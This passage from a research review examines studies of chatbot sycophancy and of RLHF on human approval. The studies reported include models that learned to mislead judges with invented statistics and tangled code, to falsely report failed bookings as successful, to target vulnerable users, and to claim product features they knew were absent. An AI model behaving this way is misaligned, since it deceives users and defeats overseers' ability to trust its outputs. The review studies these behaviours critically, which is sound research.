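In the imagined conflicts, people gave higher ratings to the reply that was wrong according to the forum's vote, the only outside standard available. That vote is itself a matter of opinion, though Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they tested the models against paid raters' judgments instead. The live chats had no outside standard. If most of those 800 people had behaved well, the higher-rated chatbot, which endorsed their actions, was also the more accurate one. The third experiment therefore shows that taking people's side raises ratings, but not how often doing so makes the answer less correct.

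The researchers also compared praise only with blame, leaving out a neutral reply because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Part of the gap may therefore come from people giving lower ratings to a chatbot that blamed them.

In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and informal and half were machine-like. Warmth had no significant effect on rated quality, ability or the wish to return. Its only effect was that agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity by less when the reply was warm. In the second experiment, people read identical replies under different labels. Those who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who thought an AI had. The label's effect was about two-thirds as large as that of agreement, which fits the evidence from sham systems that a description can raise a rating by itself.

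### Four versions of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tried to measure both accuracy and approval for the same systems, whereas an experiment on advice about quarrels has no score for accuracy. They made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its standing instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate and stay respectful. The mildly sycophantic version had to look for reasons why the user might be right and disagree only gently. The strongly sycophantic version had to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline version had no such instructions.

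They first ran all four versions on published tests. The versions did equally well on plain knowledge questions. They performed differently on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong or different answer.

In the first study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version of the chatbot and rated that version on five-point scales. In the second study, 198 other people drafted two emails, got feedback from one version and revised their drafts. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback.

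| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Accuracy after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Gain in writing score after feedback | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

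People were significantly less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, found it less respectful, and trusted it less than the baseline. Ratings of the baseline and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. Someone choosing among the four by satisfaction would therefore have rejected the version that best withstood pressure, and would have had no good reason to prefer a version that ended up right 60% of the time to one that ended up right 9% of the time.

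However, accuracy was measured in the tests and satisfaction in the policy discussions, where the questions had no correct answer and nobody was checking facts. Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell whether people would prefer the less accurate version in a conversation where its mistakes mattered. They also did not control for tone. The objective version was instructed to be respectful, yet it fell furthest behind the other version on respect. It may have been curt, or people may feel that even polite disagreement is disrespectful. These explanations call for different remedies, since a designer can fix curtness without changing the content.

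The writing study found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The confidence intervals exclude a difference from the baseline of more than about 0.2 points in either direction on a five-point scale. The average gain from feedback was only 0.3 points, so the study could have missed a difference two-thirds as large as that gain. People who used the objective version added about 15 words, compared with about 7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic one. The tasks were complaints about the wrong headphones and a noisy neighbour, which most adults can write competently without much help.

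### A rating and a result from the same conversation

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, avoided the mismatch between tests and conversations but had a much smaller sample. They gave 24 students two machine-learning programs to repair, each with four planted faults. The students worked on one program with a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions and on the other with one that corrected them. The researchers designed the chatbots to behave alike when a student's question contained no misconception. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the repaired program achieved on unseen data.

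Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the correcting chatbot and only 5% with the confirming one, a significant difference even with 24 people. Yet they did not rate the two significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. Seventeen of the 24 did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. Some of those who did worse with the confirming chatbot blamed themselves for asking poor questions.

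One student told the correcting chatbot that a model was not overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data). The chatbot correctly answered that the model was overfitting. The student ignored this and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability, still believing it had been wrong. A teacher with a false belief about the task can give a learner a low rating for a correct answer.

The students judged the result more accurately than they judged the chatbot. They agreed more strongly that the program had improved when they had worked with the correcting chatbot (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues had given them a function that displayed the program's accuracy on test data, so they could largely see whether it had improved. Subjective success can track correctness when the teacher can see the score, but in that case a researcher could use the score directly.

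### Flattery that fails

People do not always rely more on a chatbot that agrees with them. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, had 100 people answer factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half were given ordinary ChatGPT and half a version that agreed with whatever answer they proposed. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two. Of the 50 people given ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its advice throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 given the agreeing version.

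People usually ask a chatbot a factual question because they are unsure of the answer, so a chatbot that repeats their guess is no use to them. The agreement was also blatant, as Carro acknowledges. Self-reported trust in the agreeing version fell significantly only among people who saw the correct answers afterwards. But of 16 people who never saw the answers and followed the agreeing version throughout, 15 said its responses were unreliable or inaccurate.

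Praise can also make a chatbot's agreement seem insincere. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement separately in a chatbot's conversations with 224 people about self-driving cars. When the chatbot gave many compliments, people found it less authentic if it adopted their opinion (3.55 out of 7) than if it kept giving both sides (4.03). When its tone was neutral, the order reversed, with 4.09 for adopting their opinion and 3.71 for giving both sides. In a statistical model of the results, these differences in authenticity carried over into trust. The evidence is thin, since the interaction had a p-value of 0.033 and people rated the complimentary chatbot as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81). If the result holds, the worrying combination is agreement without flattery, because the tone gives people no reason to doubt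 the chatbot.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, with replies that ranged from critical through neutral and supportive to extremely flattering. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell once the replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, except in private relationship conflicts, where it rose again for the most extreme flattery.

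The largest and most reassuring of these experiments is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which gave 1,500 people decisions from a pool of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting share prices. People stated which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their leanings by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. In the tasks with correct answers, it made them more accurate (by 0.12) and more confident (by 0.14), so a favourable impression accompanied a better result here.

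Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version instructed to be more sycophantic, which raised the 29 points to 59. People found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version and were, if anything, less keen to use it again.

This seems to conflict with a result in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 500 people talked briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots (sycophantic, neutral and challenging), and 54.6% wanted to go on talking to the sycophantic one. But a second pass had removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, so it was probably less agreeable than the chatbots people normally use. Most of the conflict disappears when the experiments are grouped by what each one compared.

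| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which did better with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Says the user was wrong | Says the user was right | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, validation removed | Affirms the user | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Told to judge on the merits | Ordinary model | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary model | Told to agree | No significant difference |
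| Bo and colleagues | Corrects misconceptions | Confirms them | No significant difference on helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary model | Told to agree more | Less agreeable |
| Yu and Rau | Neutral or mildly supportive | Strongly approving | Less agreeable |
| Carro | Ordinary ChatGPT | Agrees with every answer | Less agreeable |

Ratings appear to rise with agreement up to roughly the level of an ordinary chatbot, and then to level off or fall. The tasks differ too much to draw the curve with confidence. Only Yu and Rau covered the whole range in one experiment, and their participants read about conflicts that researchers had invented with an AI's help. If the pattern is right, user ratings will reveal crude flattery, but a system that agrees a little too often will score higher than one that tells people they are wrong.

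### Repeating a view and having learned it

In value learning, agreement is easy to mistake for success. When a learner's answer matches the teacher's view, the learner may have worked out that view from her choices, or it may have repeated what she just told it.

Suppose the coffee robot can talk, and the teacher tells it that she cares most about avoiding spills and then about getting her coffee soon. She forgets to mention the laptop. At the end of the lesson, the robot says that she cares most about spills and then about speed. She will feel that it has understood her because it repeated her own words, but a robot that had ignored all her corrections could have said the same thing.

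The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests how strong this impression can be. About a thousand people had up to 12 conversations on personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Those with the sycophantic one felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew over time. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so it had no more information about them on the last day than on the first, and in that respect it was a sham learner. The feeling also grew a little with the neutral chatbot, so time or familiarity must account for part of the increase.

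In the choice experiment, people who picked the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it "understood me best", but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They could apparently distinguish feeling understood from getting useful advice when asked, and a study that records only whether users felt understood would miss this difference. More worryingly, Cheng and colleagues found that people often called the endorsing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest".

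Measuring how far the learner and the teacher agree would not solve the problem. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had people debate controversial topics with a chatbot. The people's positions hardly changed, but the chatbot's moved towards theirs, and moved further when it had personal information about them. By that measure, the chatbot's model of the person's opinion was steadily improving. A chatbot that repeats a person's views also repeats their mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items in a survival exercise before consulting an AI assistant, and those whose rankings were worse got worse advice.

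### A test that tells them apart

To distinguish an echo from a learner, a researcher needs new cases in which the teacher's stated view and her choices conflict. In the laptop case, her words correspond to weights of −5 on tilt, −1 on time and 0 on closeness to the laptop, but her choices follow the true weights of −5, −1 and −4.

| | By what she said | By what she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the straight path, over the laptop | −0.7 | −4.3 |
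| Reward of the detour | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Predicted chance that she picks the detour | 43% | 95% |

An echo predicts that she will take the straight path, while a robot that has learned from her choices predicts the detour. Evaluators have to look for cases like this, because the two predictions usually agree in everyday ones. Suppose that her words and her values conflict in only 10 cases out of 100, and that 95% of the time she picks the option she really prefers. Overall, a perfect learner predicts 95% of her choices and an echo predicts 86%, which looks good. On the 10 conflicting cases alone, the learner still scores 95%, but the echo scores only 5%.

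A researcher can find such cases without knowing her true weights. Someone else applies her stated rule to a batch of new situations, she makes her own choices in the same situations, and the researcher keeps the cases where the two differ. With the numbers above, about 14 of the 100 choices would contradict her stated view, and four or five of those would be slips rather than signs of an unstated value. If she answers every question twice, some days apart, and the researcher keeps only the contradictions that recur, the share of slips falls from about a third to about 2%, provided she doesn't repeat a slip for the same reason.

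The test also needs cases where her words and her choices agree. The researcher picked the conflicting cases because the stated rule fails there, so a learner that always predicted the opposite of what she said would get all of them right, but it would fail on the cases where the two agree.

The teacher should make these choices before the learner tells her what it thinks she wants, because the conversation can change the choices used to grade the learner. Cheng and colleagues' participants became surer of themselves after a chatbot endorsed them, so a teacher who has just heard her own view repeated might start choosing in line with it, which would make the learner's account of her accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved away from their initial leaning instead. Conlon and Schwardmann's procedure of recording a person's leaning first, and keeping a group that talks to no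 AI, would measure how much the conversation changes the choices.

An easier version of the test needs no new choices from the teacher. The researcher gives the learner the same record of her choices twice, once with her real statement and once with the opposite one, and compares the learner's predictions. Naveed and Fain ran a similar test. They told each chatbot about the same quarrel from both sides and counted how often it cleared both narrators of blame. The strongly sycophantic chatbot did so in 63% of quarrels and the objective one in 19%. The ideal figure is above zero because some quarrels have no guilty party. Similarly, a learner should give some weight to the teacher's statement, but not so much that it outweighs a long and consistent record of her choices.

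None of these tests can settle whether a person's words or choices are the better guide to her values. A woman who says she wants to eat less sugar but keeps choosing biscuits may well want her kitchen robot to go by what she says. The learner that echoes her words would then be the better one, but a score based on her choices would rank it as worse. Before running the test, the researcher should ask her whether to treat her words or her choices as the target.

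## Training experiments in which approval is the reward

In the experiments on manner, researchers told a chatbot to sound confident or agreeable, but training can produce the same manner without any such instruction. When approval is the reward, training strengthens whatever raises approval, whether that is being right or only seeming right. Researchers can find out which by measuring approval and correctness in the same model before and after training.

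Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they call the first systematic study of the effect.

### Two tasks and three rewards

In the question-answering task, the model received a question about a long passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and two possible answers. It had to pick one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult puzzle. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that puzzle, 34 on average.

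Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the models, which had about seven billion parameters and had already learned to imitate written examples. Asking a person about every output would have cost too much, so they used stand-ins for human approval. For question-answering, they tried two reward models in separate runs. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two chatbots.

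In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitates how people check programs, since participants in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, and ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

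| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

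In programming, approval and wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, so if correctness stayed exactly level, practically all the new approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward for questions, wrong verdicts rose by much more than approval did. On the same assumption, readers accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every hundred and rejected about 5 more right ones.

The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work as the original models'. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the question-answering model invented more believable statistics and quotations and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed simple tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58%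 of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure let the judges spot a missing condition. The trained model's program passed only 33%, but it passed all three tests that the judges wrote, and they wrongly judged it correct.

### One rise in approval, two possible causes

Suppose, for illustration, that a teacher judges 100 answers, half of them right. She accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so her approval rate is 60%. After training, it rises to 70%. Two very different changes could produce that rise.

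| | Before training | After, if the model is more persuasive | After, if the model is more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Right but rejected | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong but accepted | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong and rejected | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| **Approval** | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| **Accuracy** | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 67% | 57% | 86% |

The persuasive model is right no more often than before, but she accepts more of its mistakes. The accurate model makes half as many mistakes, and she judges just as she did before. She cannot tell the two apart, because she would have to know which answers are right. Her approval depends on three quantities:

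approval = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

Any of them may cause a rise in approval. If she accepts wrong answers as often as she does from the persuasive model, accuracy could fall to 40% and approval would still rise to 68%.

A careful researcher might measure her two acceptance rates in advance, on answers known to be right or wrong, and use them to convert approval into accuracy. Before training, this method correctly converts 60% approval into 50% accuracy. After training, it converts 70% approval into 75% accuracy, which is 25 points too high for the persuasive model. Training on approval can change the acceptance rates, so the researcher would have to measure them again after every round, which means checking answers against the truth anyway.

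Training on approval raises a stronger objection to teacher grading than a fixed bias would. A study could estimate a fixed bias, such as how much a confident tone adds to ratings, and correct for it. But training on approval keeps producing new ways to raise the rating, and each of them would register as progress on a test that uses the same rating.

### A control trained on the truth

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. They rewarded the question-answering model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Judges rated the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards.

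This rules out two explanations of the main result. The training procedure could improve correctness when that was rewarded, so a broken procedure does not explain why correctness stayed flat. The large increase in how convincing wrong outputs were also depended on the reward, so it is not a general effect of reinforcement learning.

The control is also a counterexample to the comparative claim about ratings. The models trained on approval received more approval than the models trained on correctness, which had learned the tasks better. In question-answering, the model trained on correctness was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and its poor explanations often left readers unsure.

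### Could the model have learned the truth?

The control does not show that the approval-based rewards resembled ordinary ones. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model was given only the opening of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of these shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The question-answering model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check whether an answer was right, so the model could learn little except how to persuade.

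Chandna and colleagues ran the original code and also found that reward rose without a gain in accuracy. Their trained models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model of similar size, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the new model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

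The rerun covered one of the three setups and had no human judges. It shows that training with a better-informed reward can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes became more convincing, which can happen even as accuracy rises. Its prompts also marked which quotations came from the passage, whereas Wen and colleagues' readers had to check this themselves.

In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team says that shortening inputs is common outside the richest laboratories. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text. This is a fair defence of the study as a model of teachers who cannot check what they approve, but a poor defence of the paper's claim to have used a standard training setup, especially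 as the paper never mentions the shortened passages.

The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. The remaining weakness is that the reward came from two easy tests that imitate human approval rather than from people.

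A passage of 5,000 tokens takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, so in three minutes the readers could get through only about a fifth of it. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. The time limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot by itself explain the rise in errors. But the rise would presumably be smaller if readers had more time, since the benchmark's correct answers come from people who had no time limit.

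Nobody outside the large companies can say exactly how closely their training resembles these experiments. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all said they use or have used RLHF, but their exact techniques are hard to pin down. One published recipe, *Rufus-Air* (2026), trains against a learned reward model only in its last stage, after a stage that rewards checkable outcomes, and adds a penalty for long answers. Checkable rewards should limit the damage from rewarding approval in programming, but they offer less protection in value learning, where the person's own judgement is often the only thing to check an answer against.

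### When the system knows who is rating it

Wen and colleagues' models had no information about the people who would judge them, whereas a chatbot that learns from its own users can pick up clues about each one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. Language models played the users, chatting with the chatbot and giving it a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones, then repeated the cycle.

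The users were designed so that a bad reply could please them. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see that it had. In others, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, or agreement with their politics. The chatbot behaved almost entirely well at first, but within a few rounds of training it was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging users to steal. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

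In the therapy-style conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users easy to please in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else proper advice. This would hardly change average scores, and a tester who tried the chatbot on 50 random users would have a 36% chance of meeting none of the vulnerable ones. Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change either.

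The experiment shows the effect of training on this kind of feedback, but not how many real people give it. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic, but their explanation of who is at risk applies well beyond their simulation. They argue that paid raters are harder to exploit because the model usually has no information about them as individuals. Value learning removes that protection because the learner is designed to learn about the person teaching it.

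### What later experiments add

The group that proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate later studied assistants trained on immediate satisfaction in more detail. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the information a shopping assistant had about a feature the customer wanted, then recorded how often it said the product had that feature.

| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
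|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The bottom row matters for the dispute over Wen and colleagues' work because the assistant had the right answer available, so missing information cannot explain its false claims. When Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same features, its answers suggested that it could still distinguish true claims from false ones but had largely stopped reporting the difference. Satisfaction rose at the same time. However, the model was small, and the researchers always chose the cheapest product so that an honest answer would often disappoint the customer.

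Results with real people are less dramatic. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Real people then compared sales pitches from one model before and after training, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Misrepresentation in those pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, which El and Zou report as a 14% increase, but with about a thousand products the difference could easily be chance. On social media, disinformation from one model rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which is too large a rise to be chance, while the other model's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

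Meta's experiment is the closest of these to commercial practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model partly on how likely users were to give a reply a heart. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% when this reward had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the larger gain is about three extra hearts per ten thousand messages.

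The replies became more "positive and bubbly", and stronger optimization for approval produced needless sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, most clearly for helpfulness under the larger weight on approval. But the helpfulness score predicts what paid raters would prefer, so the experiment shows that pleasing one group can reduce approval from another at commercial scale, and does not measure correctness.

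### Remedies that need an outside standard

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved scores on the safety tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the second model was less likely to detect.

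Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, adding a penalty for agreement to the reward. They calculate the smallest change that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. The penalty does not remove any sycophancy the model already had or target other tricks, such as invented quotations. It also depends on knowing which of the user's beliefs are false. A developer can look up whether Lucifer is a planet, but needs some other evidence to tell whether a teacher's statement about her values reflects a mistake or a preference.

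## Held-out decisions and known targets as ground truth

Researchers in value learning have two main ways to get a standard other than approval. They can hold back some of the teacher's choices and see whether the learner predicts them. This tests the learner on the teacher's own values, but there is nothing to check her choices against. Researchers can also give the teacher a reward function to teach, then compare it with the one the learner recovers. That provides an exact target, but the values in it are the experimenter's.

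### Predicting choices the learner never saw

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is a thorough study of the first kind, in which GPT-4 learned the preferences of 388 people and then predicted their decisions. In its approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model makes up its own questions as it goes. Each person taught GPT-4 one of three things: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like proper email addresses. People disagree about all three, so the model had to learn about the individual to do well.

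Each person spent up to five minutes teaching their preferences, using one of six methods. In the three GATE methods, GPT-4 invented cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. In the fourth method, the person wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the last two, used only for articles, the person labelled existing articles that the researchers had picked either at random or for variety.

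The person and the model then labelled the same unseen cases separately. The person answered yes or no, and the model gave a probability of yes. The model's score was the probability it had assigned to the person's answer, so a prediction of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

Li and colleagues subtracted the score the model got before any teaching. Without that step the results would mean little, because a model can guess many answers without knowing anything about the person. The average test question had an entropy of 0.77 bits, the same as a question on which people split about 77 to 23, where always guessing the majority answer is right about 77% of the time.

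They also kept the cost of teaching separate from its result. In their framework, a good method makes this sum small:

α × cost of teaching + β × disagreement between learner and teacher

They call the second term "alignment" but define it as a distance between two sets of answers, so lower is better. The constants α and β express how much a designer cares about each term, and Li and colleagues did not choose values for them. They gave every method five minutes, measured agreement on the unseen cases, and asked about mental demand on a seven-point scale. Readers can therefore weigh effort against agreement themselves, whereas a satisfaction rating mixes effort and result in unknown proportions.

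All three GATE methods predicted people's answers better than no teaching. The gain was significant for all three methods on articles and bread, but only for the invented cases on email addresses. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs in all three domains, though the study was too small to establish this for bread. For articles, the GATE methods were also significantly better than labelling existing examples. People generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. In this study, the less tiring methods usually taught the model at least as much, which the researchers could know only because they measured both effort and prediction accuracy.

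GPT-4 is long out of date, so these results say little about how well a current model would do. The design has aged better.

Being questioned might change a person's answers to the test. To check, Li and colleagues compared, for each test question, the share of people who said yes after GPT-4 had questioned them with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. They found no shift. A large shift in one direction is therefore unlikely, but the questions could still have made people stick more closely to what they had just told the model. Some people would then move towards yes and others towards no, so the shares might hardly change, but the model's score would rise because people's answers would be easier to predict. People could look back at their earlier answers while labelling the test cases. The researchers told them to go by their intuition if the two conflicted, but could not verify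 that they did.

Labelling the test cases also changed how people judged their own teaching. Those who taught by writing a paragraph rated how fully it covered their preferences before and after labelling, though the two questions were worded slightly differently. The average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for bread. One person had written that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". If a researcher must rely on subjective ratings of success, it seems better to collect them after the teacher has worked through some unfamiliar cases.

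### Digital twins

Researchers now apply the same test to richer models of individuals, often called digital twins. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a study by Park and colleagues in which models built from interviews and surveys predicted people's held-out survey answers 86% as accurately as the same people repeated their own answers. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark whose baseline twins were right 71.7% of the time, or 87.7% of human consistency, but reproduced only about half of its behavioural effects. A model can therefore predict single answers fairly well and still be wrong about how people respond to a change.

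*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) applies the method in a setting closer to chatbot training. It predicts which of two chatbot replies a particular rater will prefer, or whether the rater will be neutral, from the rater's earlier judgments, stated reasons and recorded use of the interface.

Prediction scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a model answered survey questions on behalf of crowdworkers when it was more than 75% confident, which was about half the time. Its answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, which the paper describes as a high degree of accuracy. But if the workers' answers to a question were roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, always guessing the average answer would do about as well.

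### Teaching a reward function that someone else chose

In the second design, the researcher tells the teacher what to want. Losey and colleagues showed people the path the robot should learn, and Merker and colleagues listed the task's goals in advance.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, used a known target to study the problem of the missing laptop feature. Their robot could detect when its existing features didn't explain a person's push, and then ask the person to teach it a new one. To teach distance from a laptop, the person placed the robot's hand above the laptop and moved the hand away until the distance felt comfortable, then repeated this from other heights and in other directions. The robot assumed that the feature weakened steadily along each movement and fitted a neural network to that pattern.

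Twelve people, nearly all men and all with a technical background, taught three such features to a simulated arm after the researchers had described each feature and shown it in a 3D picture. The researchers then compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions drawn from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any movement the person had shown. The participants' features were much closer to those the researchers had taught than to untrained ones.

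Participants' own reports of how the lessons had gone carried some information in this study. Those who scored better than average on all three features were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001). They also felt more successful and found teaching easier (p = 0.02 for both), but the survey had eleven questions, and only the difference in certainty would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. This is some of the better evidence in favour of subjective success, but it comes from only 12 people, all of whom taught with the same method. People who can tell whether their own lesson went well may still be unable to tell whether another method would have worked better.

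The mushroom-foraging experiment in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of giving feedback. Thirty-six people used formulas they were given to score mushrooms on features such as colour, smell and weight, then chose between pairs based on the scores. One group only made choices. A second also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and a third did that and described which features had mattered. The third group's answers produced more accurate reward functions, especially when the formula depended on few features. However, neither of the two richer methods differed significantly from plain choices in how strongly people agreed that they could "accurately communicate the best mushroom" (p = 0.08 and 0.77). With 12 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, as in the cup-and-ball study.

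In both experiments, people knew exactly what they were supposed to want. A mushroom forager who has been given a formula cannot forget that smell matters, the way the coffee teacher forgot about her laptop, and has no mixed feelings about it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether people can teach features they know only implicitly. Experiments with known targets test how well people communicate a preference but not how well they discover it, which may be the harder part of teaching one's own values. Known targets could also make teaching look harder than it is, since people probably find it easier to act on a lifelong dislike of spills than on six unfamiliar numbers.

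Scoring people against a known target can count a reasonable preference as a mistake. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) asked 20 people to teach a robot arm to reach a point. People saw the arm's position and an arrow for its next movement, and set a reward on a slider. Most people would presumably reward a movement towards the point. But the researchers' formula ignored direction, and it penalised large movements, even those that ended at the point, because it favoured smooth motion. Sun and colleagues describe both features as counterintuitive. Someone who wanted the arm to reach the point quickly, and rewarded it for doing so, would have scored badly.

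Half of the participants practised with the ideal reward displayed next to their own. Their errors in setting rewards fell by 83%, and the robot's deviation from the ideal path fell by 89%. On a second skill they had not practised, reaching a line, their reward errors fell by 64%. The robot's deviation fell by 70%, but this change was not significant (p = 0.27), although the abstract presents it as an effect of the training. Sun and colleagues suggest that several ways of moving earn the same reward on the second skill, so better rewards need not bring the robot closer to one particular path. The quality of the teaching and of the resulting behaviour are therefore separate results, even with a known target.

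### Mistakes that the lessons and the test share

Testing on held-out decisions avoids the artificial target, but the same person supplies both the lessons and the test. Suppose the coffee teacher wrongly believes that her cup has a watertight lid, so she always prefers a quick path that tilts the cup. Both her lessons and her held-out choices reflect that belief. A learner could predict 95% of those choices and still spill coffee on the desk. Holding out more choices would not expose the mistake, because she would make it in those too.

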